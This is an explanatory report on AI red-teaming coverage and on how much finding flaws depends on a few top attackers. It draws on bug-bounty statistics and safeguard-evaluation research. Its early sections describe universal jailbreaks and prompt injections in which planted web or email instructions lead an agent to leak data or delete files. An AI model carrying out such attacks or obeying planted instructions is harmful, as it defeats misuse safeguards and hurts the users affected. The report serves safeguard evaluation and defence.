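# How much AI red-teaming coverage depends on a small elite of attackers

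## What red-teaming coverage is and why it may depend on who attacks

Red-teaming means testing a system by having people or programs attack it on the defender's behalf. AI companies and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute do it before and after a model is released, often to learn whether a determined person could get the model to help with a weapon or a cyberattack. If testers find a working attack, they have shown that someone can break the system, but a failure to find one is harder to interpret, because the safeguard may be strong or the testers may have been weak.

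Coverage is the share of a system's exploitable failures that an evaluation has found. Nobody has a full list of those failures, so evaluators can't compute coverage directly and have to judge it partly by the quality of the attackers. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of AI risks, failing to identify a risk does not show that the risk is low, and the make-up of the red team can affect which risks it finds. If a handful of attackers make most of the discoveries, an evaluation that did not recruit them may find no failures simply because they were absent.

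### Safeguards and the attacks on them

The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* describes misuse safeguards as technical measures that keep users from getting harmful information or actions out of a model. Refusal training teaches the model to turn down dangerous requests. Filters block suspicious requests and answers, and monitors check for signs of misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) adds identity checks, account bans and daily patching of known vulnerabilities. These additions change which attacks are useful. For example, a trick that works once in a thousand tries is of little use if the developer closes the account after twenty.

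A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce what its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak can be reused on most harmful requests in a domain, though studies define it differently. Clymer and colleagues require an easy, mechanical way to rewrite any question so that the model answers as well as it would without safeguards. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, by the research nonprofit FAR.AI (2026), requires success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A model could therefore be vulnerable to a universal jailbreak under only one of these definitions.

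The user is the attacker in a jailbreak but usually the victim in a prompt injection. In an injection, an AI agent reads a web page or an email in which somebody has planted instructions, and follows them against the user's wishes. According to NIST's glossary entry *prompt injection*, the weakness comes from joining untrusted text to a prompt that a more trusted party wrote. The damage also tends to differ. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) associates jailbreaks with content that endangers the public, and injections with harm to particular people, such as leaked private data or deleted files.

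### Average case and worst case

An attempt is one try at an attack, a break is an attempt that the judges count as successful, and the attack success rate is breaks divided by attempts. This rate is an average over whatever mix of attempts the testers happened to make. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that if 520 independent test prompts produce no harmful answers, the failure rate is below 0.57%, at 95% confidence. But that bound covers only prompts from the same source, and an attacker searches for a prompt that works rather than picking one at random from a test set.

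The aim of worst-case testing is to find out whether any break exists and how hard it is to find. Nasr and colleagues take this view from computer security, where a defence must withstand the strongest possible attacker, one who knows the design and has plenty of computing power. By that standard, no experiment can certify a defence, and they write that the most one can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

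The money or effort needed to jailbreak a model is often the more practical measure. FAR.AI estimates it in dollars, while the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models by the expert effort required. There is no agreed way to judge safeguards, so GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* calls for uniform reporting of how easily people can get past them. These estimates also hold only for the attackers they are based on. FAR.AI's figure applies to someone using its own toolkit, and the organisation calls a clean result "not a certificate of safety".

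Two groups of attackers can have the same average success rate even if only one finds the worst flaw. In an invented example, two groups of ten people test the same model, which has three minor flaws and one severe one. Everyone makes 100 attempts. In the first group, each person breaks the model five times, always through the minor flaws. Nine people in the second group do the same. The tenth spends all her attempts on a single idea. She fails 95 times, changing something after each failure, and then succeeds on the last five attempts by exploiting the severe flaw, which gives her a universal jailbreak for the most dangerous category of request.

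Both groups report 50 breaks in 1,000 attempts, a success rate of 5%. If the tenth tester had not taken part, her group would have reported 45 breaks in 900 attempts, also 5%. Ranking testers by number of breaks would not single her out either, because everyone has five. "Top attackers" can therefore mean the people who find the most breaks or the people who find the hardest ones, and these may be different people.

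Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) point out in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that published success rates usually measure the share of goals met, where a goal is one harmful request, rather than breaks per attempt, and that researchers differ in how many tries they allow for each goal. If a request succeeds with probability p on any one try, the chance of at least one success in K independent tries is 1 − (1 − p)^K. With p at 1% and K at 392, that chance is 98%. In a jailbreaking paper, Huang and colleagues allowed their own method 392 sampled answers per request but scored a rival method on one.

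For the same reason, two models with the same average attack success rate can differ greatly in how vulnerable they are to repeated attempts. For example, out of 100 harmful requests, each might have a 1% chance of success per try on model A, while on model B one always works and the other 99 never do. With one try per request, the expected success rate is 1% on both models. With 100 tries per request, an attacker can expect to succeed on about 63 requests on model A but only one on model B. So even the value of a persistent attacker depends on the target model.

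According to Kaur, how much a clean result should reassure anyone depends on two probabilities, which vary with the testers as well as the model. The first, q₁, is the chance that a testing campaign breaks a model that is unsafe, and the second, q₀, is the chance that it breaks one whose risk is acceptable. After n independent campaigns that find nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe are multiplied by [(1 − q₁)/(1 − q₀)]ⁿ. If a team has a q₁ of 0.9 and a q₀ of 0.1, one failed campaign divides the odds by nine, so an observer who put the chance that the model is unsafe at 50% would lower it to 10%. If a weaker team with the same q₀ has a q₁ of 0.2, its failure would lower the observer's estimate from 50% to just 47%, even though both teams would truthfully report that they found no break.

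A high success rate does not help if the team breaks good and bad models alike. Kaur calculates that five failed campaigns by a team with q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.85 provide less evidence than one failed campaign by the team with q₁ at 0.9 and q₀ at 0.1. These values are illustrative, and the real ones are hard to obtain. A laboratory can estimate q₁ by having its testers attack a model it knows is weak. Kaur writes that laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their testers succeed against them.

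Some tests may not need the best attackers. Clymer and colleagues consider misuse by novices, people with little relevant experience and less than $30,000, and ask that testers be more competent on average than those novices. That standard is reasonable if novices have to find their own jailbreaks. Often they won't have to, because once an expert posts or sells a universal jailbreak, a novice can use it without understanding it. Clymer and colleagues account for this by having their red team search social media and black markets, and by having the developer buy up jailbreaks that a novice could afford. How much an evaluation loses without the best attackers therefore depends partly on how quickly their jailbreaks would have spread.

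### Measuring concentration

The simplest measure of inequality among attackers is the top share, which is the fraction of all finds made by the top participants, such as the top ten or the top 1%. A percentage is easy to misread because it depends on who counts as a participant. If 1,000 people sign up for a competition and 100 of them find something, the top 1% is ten people if everyone who signed up counts, but one person if only those who found something count.

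The tail exponent, γ, describes the shape of the whole upper end of the distribution. In many unequal populations, the chance that someone has more than x finds falls roughly as x^(−γ), a pattern called a power law. A lower γ means more concentration. When γ is 2, a quarter as many people have more than 20 finds as have more than 10, and when γ is 1, half as many do. If the entire distribution follows the law and γ is above 1, the top fraction p of participants holds p^(1 − 1/γ) of the finds. The top 1% then holds 10% of the finds when γ is 2 and about 46% when γ is 1.2. When γ is 1 or below, the formula fails, because the theoretical average is infinite, and in any real list a few enormous counts make up much of the total.

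Luck alone can make attackers' results unequal. Suppose 100 equally skilled people put in equal effort and average one find each, with the finds distributed at random. More than a third of them will find nothing, and the luckiest ten will make about 30% of the finds. The top attackers' share therefore means little unless it exceeds what luck would produce.

### Skill, effort and the counting rule

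Suppose one participant holds 90% of the finds, far more than luck would explain. She may be better at attacking, or she may have tried more often. If she made nine finds in 900 attempts and her only rival made one in 100, she would hold 90% of the finds even though both succeeded 1% of the time. The organisers may also have counted repeats separately, so that one trick reworded forty times, or run against forty models, became forty finds.

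These situations affect coverage very differently. If she is more skilled, a test without her may miss flaws that other people would not find even with extra hours. If she only worked longer, the organiser can make up the difference by paying anyone competent to work the missing hours. If the counting rule produced the gap in scores, a test without her would miss only one flaw, however large the gap.

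Repeats are the easiest of these to check. An analyst can group the breaks by underlying flaw, count each flaw once per person and recompute the top share, although deciding when two attacks exploit the same flaw takes judgement. Crediting only the first person to report a flaw also distorts the results, because someone who is a day faster than everybody else gets all the credit, even if five others would have found the flaw within days. Counting duplicate reports helps correct this because they record rediscovery, the finding of the same flaw by a second, independent person or team. If several people found a flaw, the test would probably have caught it without its top attacker.

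Separating skill from effort requires records of the hours and attempts that produced nothing. The safeguard evaluation that Clymer and colleagues propose would supply much of this information. For each red-teamer, it plots the number of harmful requests they have got the model to fulfil against the time they have spent. If two people's curves coincide but one continues for longer, the difference is effort, whereas skill is the likelier explanation if one curve is well above the other after the same number of hours. Hours are a safer unit than attempts because, as Kaur notes, an expert who makes a hundred probes, each shaped by the answer to the last, has run one trial and not a hundred. Breaks per attempt can therefore make a patient specialist look mediocre, and in the invented example the most valuable tester had the same rate as her colleagues.

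Even with good logs, skill and effort are hard to separate, because people who succeed early have a reason to carry on, and the practice makes them more skilled. Selection can also hide differences. Clymer and colleagues would drop contractors who do much worse than the rest, which may keep the others motivated but leaves a more uniform pool. The best evidence would come from giving everyone the same targets and the same number of hours, then repeating the exercise on new targets. If the ranking stayed much the same, it would be hard to attribute to luck or long hours.

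### Why software is the natural comparison

Software security has a much longer record of this kind of work. For more than a decade, companies have run large-scale bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting security flaws, leaving records of who reported which flaw, when, and often for how much money. People in AI security already treat software security as a model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that AI needs the disclosure system that cybersecurity built decades ago. After OpenAI and Anthropic launched bounties for safeguard bypasses, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre and the AI Security Institute likened such programmes to software vulnerability disclosure (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*).

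The comparison has limits. Red-teaming took its name from cybersecurity, but CSET's *What Does AI Red Teaming Actually Mean* reports that some experts think attacking a model through prompts is closer to stress-testing software than to traditional cyber red-teaming. A software flaw also tends to be well defined and removable with one patch, whereas a jailbreak may work on only one try in fifty and return in a new wording after a fix. Bounty records usually list the reports people filed but not the time they spent on unsuccessful searches, so a large share of reports from the top bug hunters could reflect either skill or long hours.

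## How unequally bug bounty hunters find vulnerabilities

Netscape launched the first known bug bounty in 1995, but bounties became common only after platforms such as HackerOne began running them for many companies at once. Researchers have used public bounty records to count how many vulnerabilities each person found. In most of these counts, the totals differ greatly from person to person, though how much they differ depends a good deal on whom the researchers included and what they accepted as a find.

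### The tail exponent on HackerOne

*Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (Maillart, Zhao and colleagues, 2018) studied 35 public HackerOne programmes, using data up to February 2016. It counted only finds that earned a reward, and it counted each person separately in each programme, so somebody with eight finds in each of five programmes appears as five entries of eight rather than one entry of forty. It excluded another 45 public programmes because they published too little about their rewards. The data also contain no private programmes, which hunters can join only by invitation. If companies invite the best hunters to those, the data leave out some of their work.

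The upper part of the distribution followed a power law with a tail exponent of 1.63 ± 0.07. At that exponent, about 32 of every 100 hunters with more than ten finds in a programme have more than twenty, and about ten have more than forty.

To derive the top-share formula, suppose that everyone has at least m finds and that the whole distribution follows the power law. Only a fraction p of people then exceed m × p^(−1/γ) finds, so that count is the threshold for the top group. In a power law, the people above any threshold average γ/(γ − 1) times that threshold. The overall average is therefore γ/(γ − 1) × m, since m is the threshold for the whole population. The top group's share of all finds is p times its average, divided by the overall average. The γ/(γ − 1) and the m cancel, leaving p^(1 − 1/γ).

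With an exponent γ of 1.63, the top 1% of hunters make about 17% of the finds and the top 20% make about 54%. Given the uncertainty in γ, the top 1%'s share could range from roughly 15% to 19%. Lowering γ to about 1.16 would produce the familiar 80/20 split, in which 20% of hunters make 80% of the finds, and would roughly triple the top 1%'s share to 53%.

A power law can't hold indefinitely in practice, because hunters have limited time and programmes have a limited number of bugs. Maillart and colleagues report an upper cut-off, but give it as about 40 finds in the text and about 400 in a figure caption. If the power law starts at one find and hunters stop when they reach the cut-off, a cut-off of 400 lowers the top 1%'s share of finds only slightly, to about 16%, while a cut-off of 40 lowers it to about 12%.

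### Counts from other programmes

*Fixing a Hole*, a book chapter by Ryan Ellis, Keman Huang, Michael Siegel, Katie Moussouris and James Houghton, covers 61 HackerOne programmes over 23 months and Facebook's programme over 45 months. According to *On Bounties and Boffins*, a review of the chapter by the security consultancy Trail of Bits, the 7% of participants with ten or more paid bugs received 1,622 of the 4,145 bounties, or 39%. The top 1% in each dataset, 13 people in all, received 435 bounties, about 10% of the total.

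With γ at 1.63, the formula predicts 36% for the top 7%, close to the real figure, but 17% for the top 1%, well above the real figure. Very high counts are evidently rarer than a pure power law predicts. Of the two cut-offs, 40 looks right and 400 looks like a misprint. In the chapter's figures, the six most prolific HackerOne hunters had a combined 161 bounties across all 61 programmes, so none of them can have had 400 in one programme, although the two samples are not identical.

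*Understanding the Heterogeneity of Contributors in Bug Bounty Programs* (Hata, Guo and Babar, 2017) gathered more than 6,400 names and accounts from the public credits of 82 programmes and merged them by hand into 2,504 individuals. About 60% of these people had a single bounty, and the top 20% had 64% of all bounties, which corresponds to a γ of about 1.38. The real gap is probably wider, because some programmes listed only the names of contributors for a given period, such as a year, and the paper then counted one find per person per period, however many that person had made.

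The 80/20 figure comes from a study of open-source projects rather than bounty platforms. *Who are Vulnerability Reporters?* (Alexopoulos, Meneely and colleagues, 2021) traced 4,756 vulnerabilities in four large projects to 2,193 reporters. The projects were the Mozilla suite (which includes the Firefox browser), the Linux kernel, the PHP programming language and the Apache web server. The vulnerabilities were all listed in the CVE catalogue, the standard public register of software flaws. Across all four projects, around 20% of reporters accounted for around 80% of reports.

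The individual projects vary more than that summary suggests. At Mozilla, 22% of reporters made 78% of the reports. The split was 28% and 72% for Linux, 30% and 70% for PHP, and 41% and 59% for Apache. If each followed a pure power law throughout, γ would be about 1.20 for Mozilla, 1.35 for Linux, 1.42 for PHP and 2.45 for Apache. Apache's low concentration may reveal little about its hunters. The researchers could name reporters for only 196 Apache vulnerabilities and found 160 people among them, which left few finds beyond one per person.

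The gap between hunters is by far the widest on Open Bug Bounty, a volunteer platform that pays nothing and accepts only two simple kinds of website flaw. *A Bug Bounty Perspective on the Disclosure of Web Vulnerabilities* (Ruohonen and Allodi, 2018) counted 158,794 flaws reported by 703 people between 2015 and late 2017. One person reported over 23,000, more than 14% of the total. The median participant reported ten, while the average was about 226.

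A power law starting at one find has a median of ten only if γ is about 0.3, which is too low for the top-share formula to work. Ruohonen and Allodi found that a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the counts follow a bell curve, fitted slightly better than a power law. A log-normal can also be extremely unequal, but its tail eventually falls faster than a power law's.

The usual counter-example is Wooyun, once China's main disclosure programme for web flaws. Zhao, Grossklags and Chen (2014), in *An exploratory study of white hat behaviors*, analysed 16,446 reports by 3,254 "white hats", hackers who report flaws rather than exploit them. Dark Reading's *Diverse White Hat Community Leads To Diverse Vuln Disclosures* put the top contributors' share at only 2% to 4% of reports. Campus Technology's *Research Examines Role of White Hat Hacker Community* (2015) reported that the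 study concluded the whole community, rather than a few experts, plays the key role.

A 2% share of Wooyun's reports is hard to interpret without knowing how many people filed them. It comes to about 330 reports, and the average participant filed five. One person filing all 330 would be far above that average, but if fifty people filed them, each filed only slightly more than average.

| Source | Who counts as a participant | What counts as a find | Concentration |
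|---|---|---|---|
| Maillart and colleagues | Each rewarded researcher, separately in each of 35 programmes | A rewarded report | γ = 1.63, so the top 20% would hold 54% |
| *Fixing a Hole*, as reported by Trail of Bits | People paid by 61 HackerOne programmes or by Facebook | A paid bug | Top 7% hold 39%, top 1% about 10% |
| Hata and colleagues | 2,504 individuals across 82 programmes | A bounty, or a period in which the person's name was listed | Top 20% hold 64% |
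| Alexopoulos and colleagues | 2,193 people and organisations across four projects | Credit for a flaw in the CVE catalogue | About 20% hold about 80% |
| Ruohonen and Allodi | 703 volunteers on one platform | A flaw on a website | One person holds over 14% |

### Why the figures differ

Pooling several programmes usually makes finds look more concentrated, because prolific hunters work on many targets. In *Fixing a Hole*, the top 1% submitted bugs to nearly five programmes each on average. Maillart and colleagues also measured how often a researcher reaches a k-th find, which shows the tail of the distribution because anyone who reaches a k-th find has made at least k. That frequency fell roughly as k^(−1.85) within a single programme and as k^(−1.05) across all programmes. The same hunters clearly look far more unequal when their work in different programmes is added up, although an exponent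 of 1.05 is too close to 1 to take literally the formula's estimate that the top 1% make 80% of finds.

Pooling can't explain the 80/20 result, however, because only 83 of the more than 2,000 reporters in the open-source study had reported flaws in more than one of the four projects. A likelier reason is that Alexopoulos and colleagues counted "reporting entities", some of which are organisations or teams. The only entity that reported flaws in all four projects was iDefense, a bounty programme that probably passed on the work of many people. A third of the Mozilla flaws came from inside Mozilla, where finding them may be part of someone's job. The records also cover about two decades, so persistent reporters had much longer to build up a total than in the 23 months of HackerOne data in *Fixing a Hole*.

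Leaving out unpaid reports also changes which researchers are counted. *Making Markets for Information Security* (Wachs, 2022) covers 124,172 publicly listed HackerOne reports by 14,371 researchers from 2014 to 2021. Only about 19% of the reports show a payment, though some of the others may have earned money that the company did not disclose. A study limited to reports with visible payments would exclude about four-fifths of the list, including every report by researchers who never received a visible payment. Wachs estimates that even the full public list covers only about a fifth of the vulnerabilities that HackerOne handles.

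Counting everyone who signed up would distort the top hunters' share of finds even more. HackerOne advertised over 300,000 sign-ups, but Trail of Bits points out that these include dormant accounts and people who never find a bug. HackerOne's *The 2020 Hacker Report* put new registrations at nearly 850 a day. The HackerOne sample in *Fixing a Hole* contained about 600 people with paid bugs. The top 1% of those is six people, but the top 1% of 300,000 accounts is 3,000, enough to include every paid hunter in the sample and credit the "top 1%" with all of the sample's finds.

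A tail exponent also describes only the part of the list that the researchers fitted it to. If the power law in the HackerOne data begins at, say, five finds, then the 17% is the share of finds made by the top 1% of people with at least five, counting only that group's finds. The share among all participants could be higher or lower, depending on how many people have one or two finds. A direct count, such as the 64% that Hata and colleagues report, is therefore safer than a share calculated from γ, provided the finds were counted properly.

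These differences lead to opposite advice. Maillart and colleagues found that the number of bugs found in a programme rose as the 1.10th power of the number of researchers, so a programme with twice as many researchers had slightly more than twice as many bugs found. They conclude that companies should keep recruiting newcomers, and write that no single researcher can find most of the bugs in a programme. Ruohonen and Allodi infer from the gap on Open Bug Bounty that just adding people is unlikely to turn up many more bugs.

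Neither inference is reliable. Large, high-paying or buggy targets attract more hunters and also contain more to find, so comparing programmes can't show how many more vulnerabilities another hundred hunters would find in any one of them. On Open Bug Bounty, the next newcomer to add many findings may be someone with a good scanner.

### Skill, hours and tools

Luck alone would not produce gaps this wide. The open-source projects had about 2.2 vulnerabilities per reporter. If equally able reporters had found them at random, with everyone finding at least one, the top 20% would have found about 37% of them instead of around 80%. It is hard to tell from the records what else separates the prolific reporters from the rest.

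The biggest obstacle is the lack of data on hunters' hours, a gap Maillart and colleagues acknowledge. The seven most prolific hunters in Facebook's programme averaged 0.87 bugs a month, but that figure doesn't show how long they searched. *Fixing a Hole* lists practice, raw talent, and the difference between professionals and hobbyists as possible explanations for its elite. Trail of Bits adds that a top account might belong to a team, or to a specialist who uses scanners and alerts to catch easy bugs when a new programme opens.

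In a small survey by Hata and colleagues, the time spent finding a bug varied widely. They divided active contributors into generalists, who reported to many programmes, and specialists, who concentrated on targets such as the Chromium and Firefox browsers. Among the seven people who replied, the generalists spent at most six hours on an average bug, while the specialists mostly needed between one day and a week. One specialist reported a few hours of personal time but days or weeks of computer time. Seven replies are too few to generalise from, but they show that counting finds or human hours can miss some of the effort.

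Automated scanning probably explains much of the gap between hunters on Open Bug Bounty. Ruohonen and Allodi argue that people could not have found so many flaws by inspecting websites manually. Nearly all the flaws were cross-site scripting, which lets an attacker run code in another visitor's browser, and a program can test many sites for it. Only about 26% of the affected domains had more than one reported flaw, as one would expect if hunters were scanning many sites rather than studying particular ones.

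Writing a good scanner takes skill, so the leader's 23,000 finds reflect skill as well as long hours. But the platform counted each find separately, so they may all come from one good idea.

Specialisation is the best sign of real differences in expertise. For each reporter with more than 20 finds in a project, Alexopoulos and colleagues compared the types of flaw the reporter had found with the project's overall mix. At Mozilla, 33 of the 49 reporters differed significantly from that mix, and 21 of those 33 had more than half of their finds in one category. In Linux, 16 of 18 did, and 13 had a dominant category.

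Some prolific hunters concentrated on memory errors, and the researchers suspect that they run fuzzers, programs that bombard software with malformed input until it crashes. Others concentrated on faults in security measures, such as permissions and cryptography, which fuzzers miss because they don't usually cause a crash. If so, a test that lost the second group could not make up for the loss by running fuzzers for longer. But this specialisation shows only that prolific hunters differ in what they look for, not that they find more per hour.

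Studies of rewarded reports also leave out the duplicates that would show when more than one hunter found the same flaw, because bounties generally pay only for the first valid report. According to figures cited by Trail of Bits, 4% to 5% of submissions to the public programmes of Google, Facebook and GitHub qualified for payment. Many of the others were trivial or mistaken, but some were duplicates.

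### Whether the heaviest finders find the worst flaws

Trail of Bits says that the most prolific hunters in *Fixing a Hole* also reported the most critical and valuable bugs, but the payments only modestly support this. The top six on HackerOne received about $1,180 per bug, based on the earnings and rates that Trail of Bits quotes, while the average visible payment in the data that Wachs collected was $1,047. The comparison is rough because the periods differ, but a group that specialised in the worst flaws should exceed the average by more than that. Facebook's top seven received about $3,300 per bug, but without a figure for Facebook's other hunters, this may only mean that Facebook paid well.

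The 35-programme study offers somewhat better evidence. A researcher's total reward within a programme grew roughly as the number of finds to the power 1.40, so somebody with ten finds would have earned about 25 times as much as somebody with one, or 2.5 times as much per find. Prolific hunters may move on to harder flaws, they may have been better from the start, or hunters may make more of their finds in the programmes that pay best.

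Bounty size is a poor guide to a flaw's severity. Munaiah and Meneely, cited by Hata and colleagues, analyzed 703 vulnerabilities in 24 products and found only a weak correlation between a flaw's severity score and the bounty paid for it.

On Open Bug Bounty, the participants who found the most flaws slightly favoured less popular websites. The most productive quarter of participants found almost all the flaws on sites too obscure to have a popularity rank. Ruohonen and Allodi had hypothesised the opposite, that productive hackers would pursue prestigious targets. They again suspect automation, since a scanner that follows links need not favour famous sites. The ranking of participants also counts every flaw equally, however few visitors it affects.

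The browser specialists in the survey by Hata and colleagues are the clearest example of how ranking hunters by volume can mislead. Programmes for browsers and operating systems offered $500 to $100,000 per flaw, compared with $25 to $15,000 for websites and mobile apps. A specialist who needs a week to find each browser bug will rank far below a generalist who finds a website bug every afternoon, even if the browser bug is the one a serious attacker would want. An organiser who recruited from the top of that ranking might well leave the specialist out.

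## Diminishing returns, turnover and pay among bug hunters

A ranking of bug hunters adds up finds made over months or years. It doesn't show how quickly finds decline as a programme ages, how long the top hunters stay, or what would attract others like them. These things matter to an organiser choosing between courting a few proven hunters and continually recruiting new ones.

### Falling returns within a programme

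Bug hunters often leave programmes that still have bugs and pay for them, and Maillart and colleagues built a model to explain why. In the model, after each find, a hunter has a fixed chance β, below 1, of finding another bug in the same programme, so the chance of finding n more is β^n. Each bounty is Λ times the last, because bugs found later tend to earn more.

Suppose each find leaves a probability β of another, and each bounty is Λ times the last. If Λ is above 1, a hunter's total earnings after n finds grow roughly as Λ^n, so earning a total of x takes about ln x ÷ ln Λ finds. The chance of making at least that many finds is β^(ln x ÷ ln Λ), which equals x^(−μ), where μ = |ln β| ÷ ln Λ. Earnings therefore follow a power law. For example, μ is about 1.7 if β is 50% and Λ is 1.5. If bounties never grow, the chance of earning at least x falls exponentially as x increases, and very large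 totals are much rarer.

Maillart and colleagues apply the model to HackerOne by multiplying the frequency of a researcher's k-th find in one programme, which falls as k^(−1.85), by the total reward for k finds, which grows as k^1.40. The resulting expected payoff falls as k^(−0.45), so at ten finds it is about 35% of its level at one find. To keep it level, ten finds would have to earn 71 times as much as one, but they earn about 25 times as much.

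Adding up each hunter's finds across all programmes reverses the result. The frequency then falls only as k^(−1.05) and the reward grows as k^1.24, so the expected payoff rises as k^0.19 and is about 1.5 times as high at ten finds as at one. By this measure, hunters do better by moving to new programmes than by continuing to search the same one.

Maillart and colleagues explain this with an older theory by Brady, Anderson and Ball, which holds that each tester's skills and habits expose some bugs and not others. Once a hunter has found the bugs that suit her, she needs a new target, and the programme needs someone with different skills and habits to find the rest.

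However, the exponents don't show that individual hunters run out of ideas. If the frequency falls as k^(−1.85), only about 28% of hunters with one find make a second, but about 84% of those with ten make an eleventh. The chance of another find therefore rises with each find, although it is fixed in the model. The most likely reason is that casual participants drop out early, leaving the able and committed. A hunter keeps the bounties she has earned, so her decision to continue should depend on the next bounty and the hours it will take. The next bounty also grows with k, but nobody recorded the hours.

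The cut-off in the distribution is better evidence of a personal limit, since hardly anyone seems to find more than about 40 bugs in one programme. But the records don't show whether hunters stopped because they could find nothing more, got bored or received a better offer.

### How programmes age

Discoveries also slow down for the programme as a whole. Across the 35 programmes, weekly discoveries fell roughly as t^(−0.4), where t is the time since launch. At that rate, a programme gets about 40% as many discoveries in its tenth week as in its first, and about 21% as many per week after a year. The total keeps growing as t^0.6, so the second year adds about half as many discoveries as the first. Individual programmes can differ from this pattern. Twitter's rate was almost constant, and discoveries at the Russian social network VKontakte peaked months after launch.

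Bugs get more expensive as a programme finds more of them. Maillart and colleagues found that a programme's total spending grew as the number of bugs raised to the power 1.27, so ten times as many bugs cost about 19 times as much.

Bug reports could slow down because the easy bugs have been found or because hunters have left. To test whether hunters were leaving for newer programmes, Maillart and colleagues compared monthly reports to existing programmes with the number of programmes launched that month. In their simplest regression, each launch was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to every existing programme. When they compared each programme only with itself over time, the estimated loss shrank with age and vanished at about 16 months, although they had expected the oldest programmes to lose the most.

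Sridhar and Ng (2021), in *Hacking for good*, found no statistically significant effect of new programmes. They used HackerOne's internal records from 2014 to 2020, which cover both private and public programmes, and Ng worked for the company. They object that the earlier regression may have cause and effect reversed, since companies might launch programmes because existing ones are getting many reports. But that would make launches coincide with more reports, so it can't by itself explain the earlier negative result. The results may differ because the samples differ. Sridhar and Ng suggest that private programmes have a steadier group of hunters, and HackerOne may have recruited enough new people for the new programmes.

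They do agree that programmes receive fewer valid reports as they age. Programmes at the 75th percentile of age received 2.56 fewer valid reports a month than those at the 25th percentile, other things being equal. That is a large difference, since the median programme gets four. The real effect of age may be even larger, because companies often widen a programme's scope (the range of systems that hunters may attack) over time, and the regression doesn't account for this.

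A falling discovery rate is therefore weak evidence that testers have found most of a system's flaws, because the rate also falls when good hunters leave. Counting reports alone isn't enough to distinguish between the two causes.

### Whether more hunters find more bugs

The best-known argument for recruiting a crowd comes from a study in which total finds grew as the 1.10th power of the number of researchers in a programme. One problem is that buggy and well-paying targets attract more people. Another is that the study used data on rewards, so it counted only researchers who found something. Suppose 1,000 equally able people search each of two programmes, one with 20 bugs and the other with 600, and a random searcher gets the credit for each bug. On average, about 20 people will earn a reward in the first programme and about 451 in the second. Finds would then appear to grow as the 1.09th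 power of the number of researchers, even though the same number of people searched both programmes.

The Covid-19 pandemic provides a better test, because it gave many people more time to hunt for bugs regardless of how buggy the targets were. *The Simple Economics of an External Shock* (Zrahia, Gandal and colleagues, 2022) studied the pandemic's effect on Bugcrowd, HackerOne's main rival, by comparing March to May 2020 with the same months in other years. The data include duplicate reports, which studies of rewarded reports leave out.

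| March to May | Valid reports | Valid reports from newcomers | Newcomers' share | Share of valid reports that earned money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9,525 | 1,979 | 21% | 36–37% |
| 2020 | 25,864 | 10,737 | 42% | 16% |
| 2021 | 10,195 | 1,166 | 11% | 36–37% |

From 2019 to 2020, the number of active researchers grew by 72% and valid reports by 172%. But because so many were duplicates, the number of paid reports rose only about 20%, from about 3,400 to about 4,100. If finds scaled with the number of researchers to the power of 1.10, 72% more researchers should have produced about 82% more finds. Some of the 20% increase may have come from new targets, since the number of active private programmes grew by 91%.

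Zrahia and colleagues think the platform had too few programmes for its new hunters. They estimate that paid reports would have more than doubled if the number of programmes had grown enough to keep the paid share at its usual level. Most newcomers could enter only public programmes, where 7% of valid reports earned money in 2020, compared with 20% to 22% in 2019 and 2021. It is uncertain whether they would have done better in private programmes, which select their hunters and may have harder bugs.

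An organiser testing a single system can't spread newcomers over more targets, so the pandemic surge in bug hunters suggests that a large, unselected crowd will mostly rediscover the same flaws. It is weaker evidence of what a few skilled newcomers would add, because the pandemic brought in people with spare time, whatever their skill.

### Turnover

Most people who try bug hunting soon give up. Among those who joined Bugcrowd from 2017 to 2020, 71% to 76% were no longer active in their second year, and 30% to 35% of the rest had left by the third. About 16 to 20 of every 100 people who joined were therefore still active in their third year. Submissions fell faster among people who joined during the pandemic. They made 89% fewer in spring 2021 than a year earlier, while earlier cohorts made 43% to 62% fewer in their second year than in their first.

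Bug hunters who stay are paid for a larger share of their valid reports each year. They may be improving with practice, but the average share would also rise if weaker hunters left or if those who stayed received more invitations to private programmes, where fewer people compete for each bug.

The top of the ranking also changes. Bugcrowd's top 100 researchers, ranked anew each year, earned 43% of all rewards in 2017 but only 23% in 2020. A group of 100 naturally accounts for less of a platform that is growing quickly, so the drop doesn't mean the best hunters had become less skilled.

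How long leading bug reporters stay active in open-source software depends heavily on the project. Alexopoulos and colleagues studied the ten most prolific reporters in each of four projects. At Mozilla, the median gap between a top reporter's first and latest report was more than eight years, and reporters typically took about three years to reach peak output. For Linux, the median gap was only three years. In every project except Mozilla, top reporters typically made their last report about a year after their best year. These figures are minimums because some reporters may report again, but a list of last year's best attackers can still go out of date quickly.

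Roughly half of the people who report a flaw in Linux or Mozilla in a given year are reporting to that project for the first time. Alexopoulos and colleagues therefore call newcomers significant contributors, but newcomers' share of reporters may not match their share of the flaws found. Counts of valid reports are available for Bugcrowd, where newcomers submitted 21% of them in spring 2019 and 11% in spring 2021. Experienced hunters therefore submitted most of the valid reports in normal years, although nearly all of them had joined as unknowns not long before.

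### What higher rewards buy

A programme that cannot prevent departures might try to attract replacements by raising rewards. Economists measure the response to pay by its elasticity, the percentage change in finds divided by the percentage change in reward. At an elasticity of 0.2, doubling the reward brings about 20% more finds.

Sridhar and Ng put the elasticity of valid reports to bounty size between 0.1 and 0.2 for a typical HackerOne programme. In their regressions, multiplying the bounty by about 2.7 brought roughly 0.7 to 0.8 more valid reports a month, a small gain even for the median programme, which had four reports. They conclude that hunters work largely for experience, reputation or altruism. But they warn that their estimate is probably too low, because they could not control for bug severity. A programme that pays more for severe bugs, which take longer to find, will have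 higher average bounties and fewer reports even if hunters respond strongly to pay.

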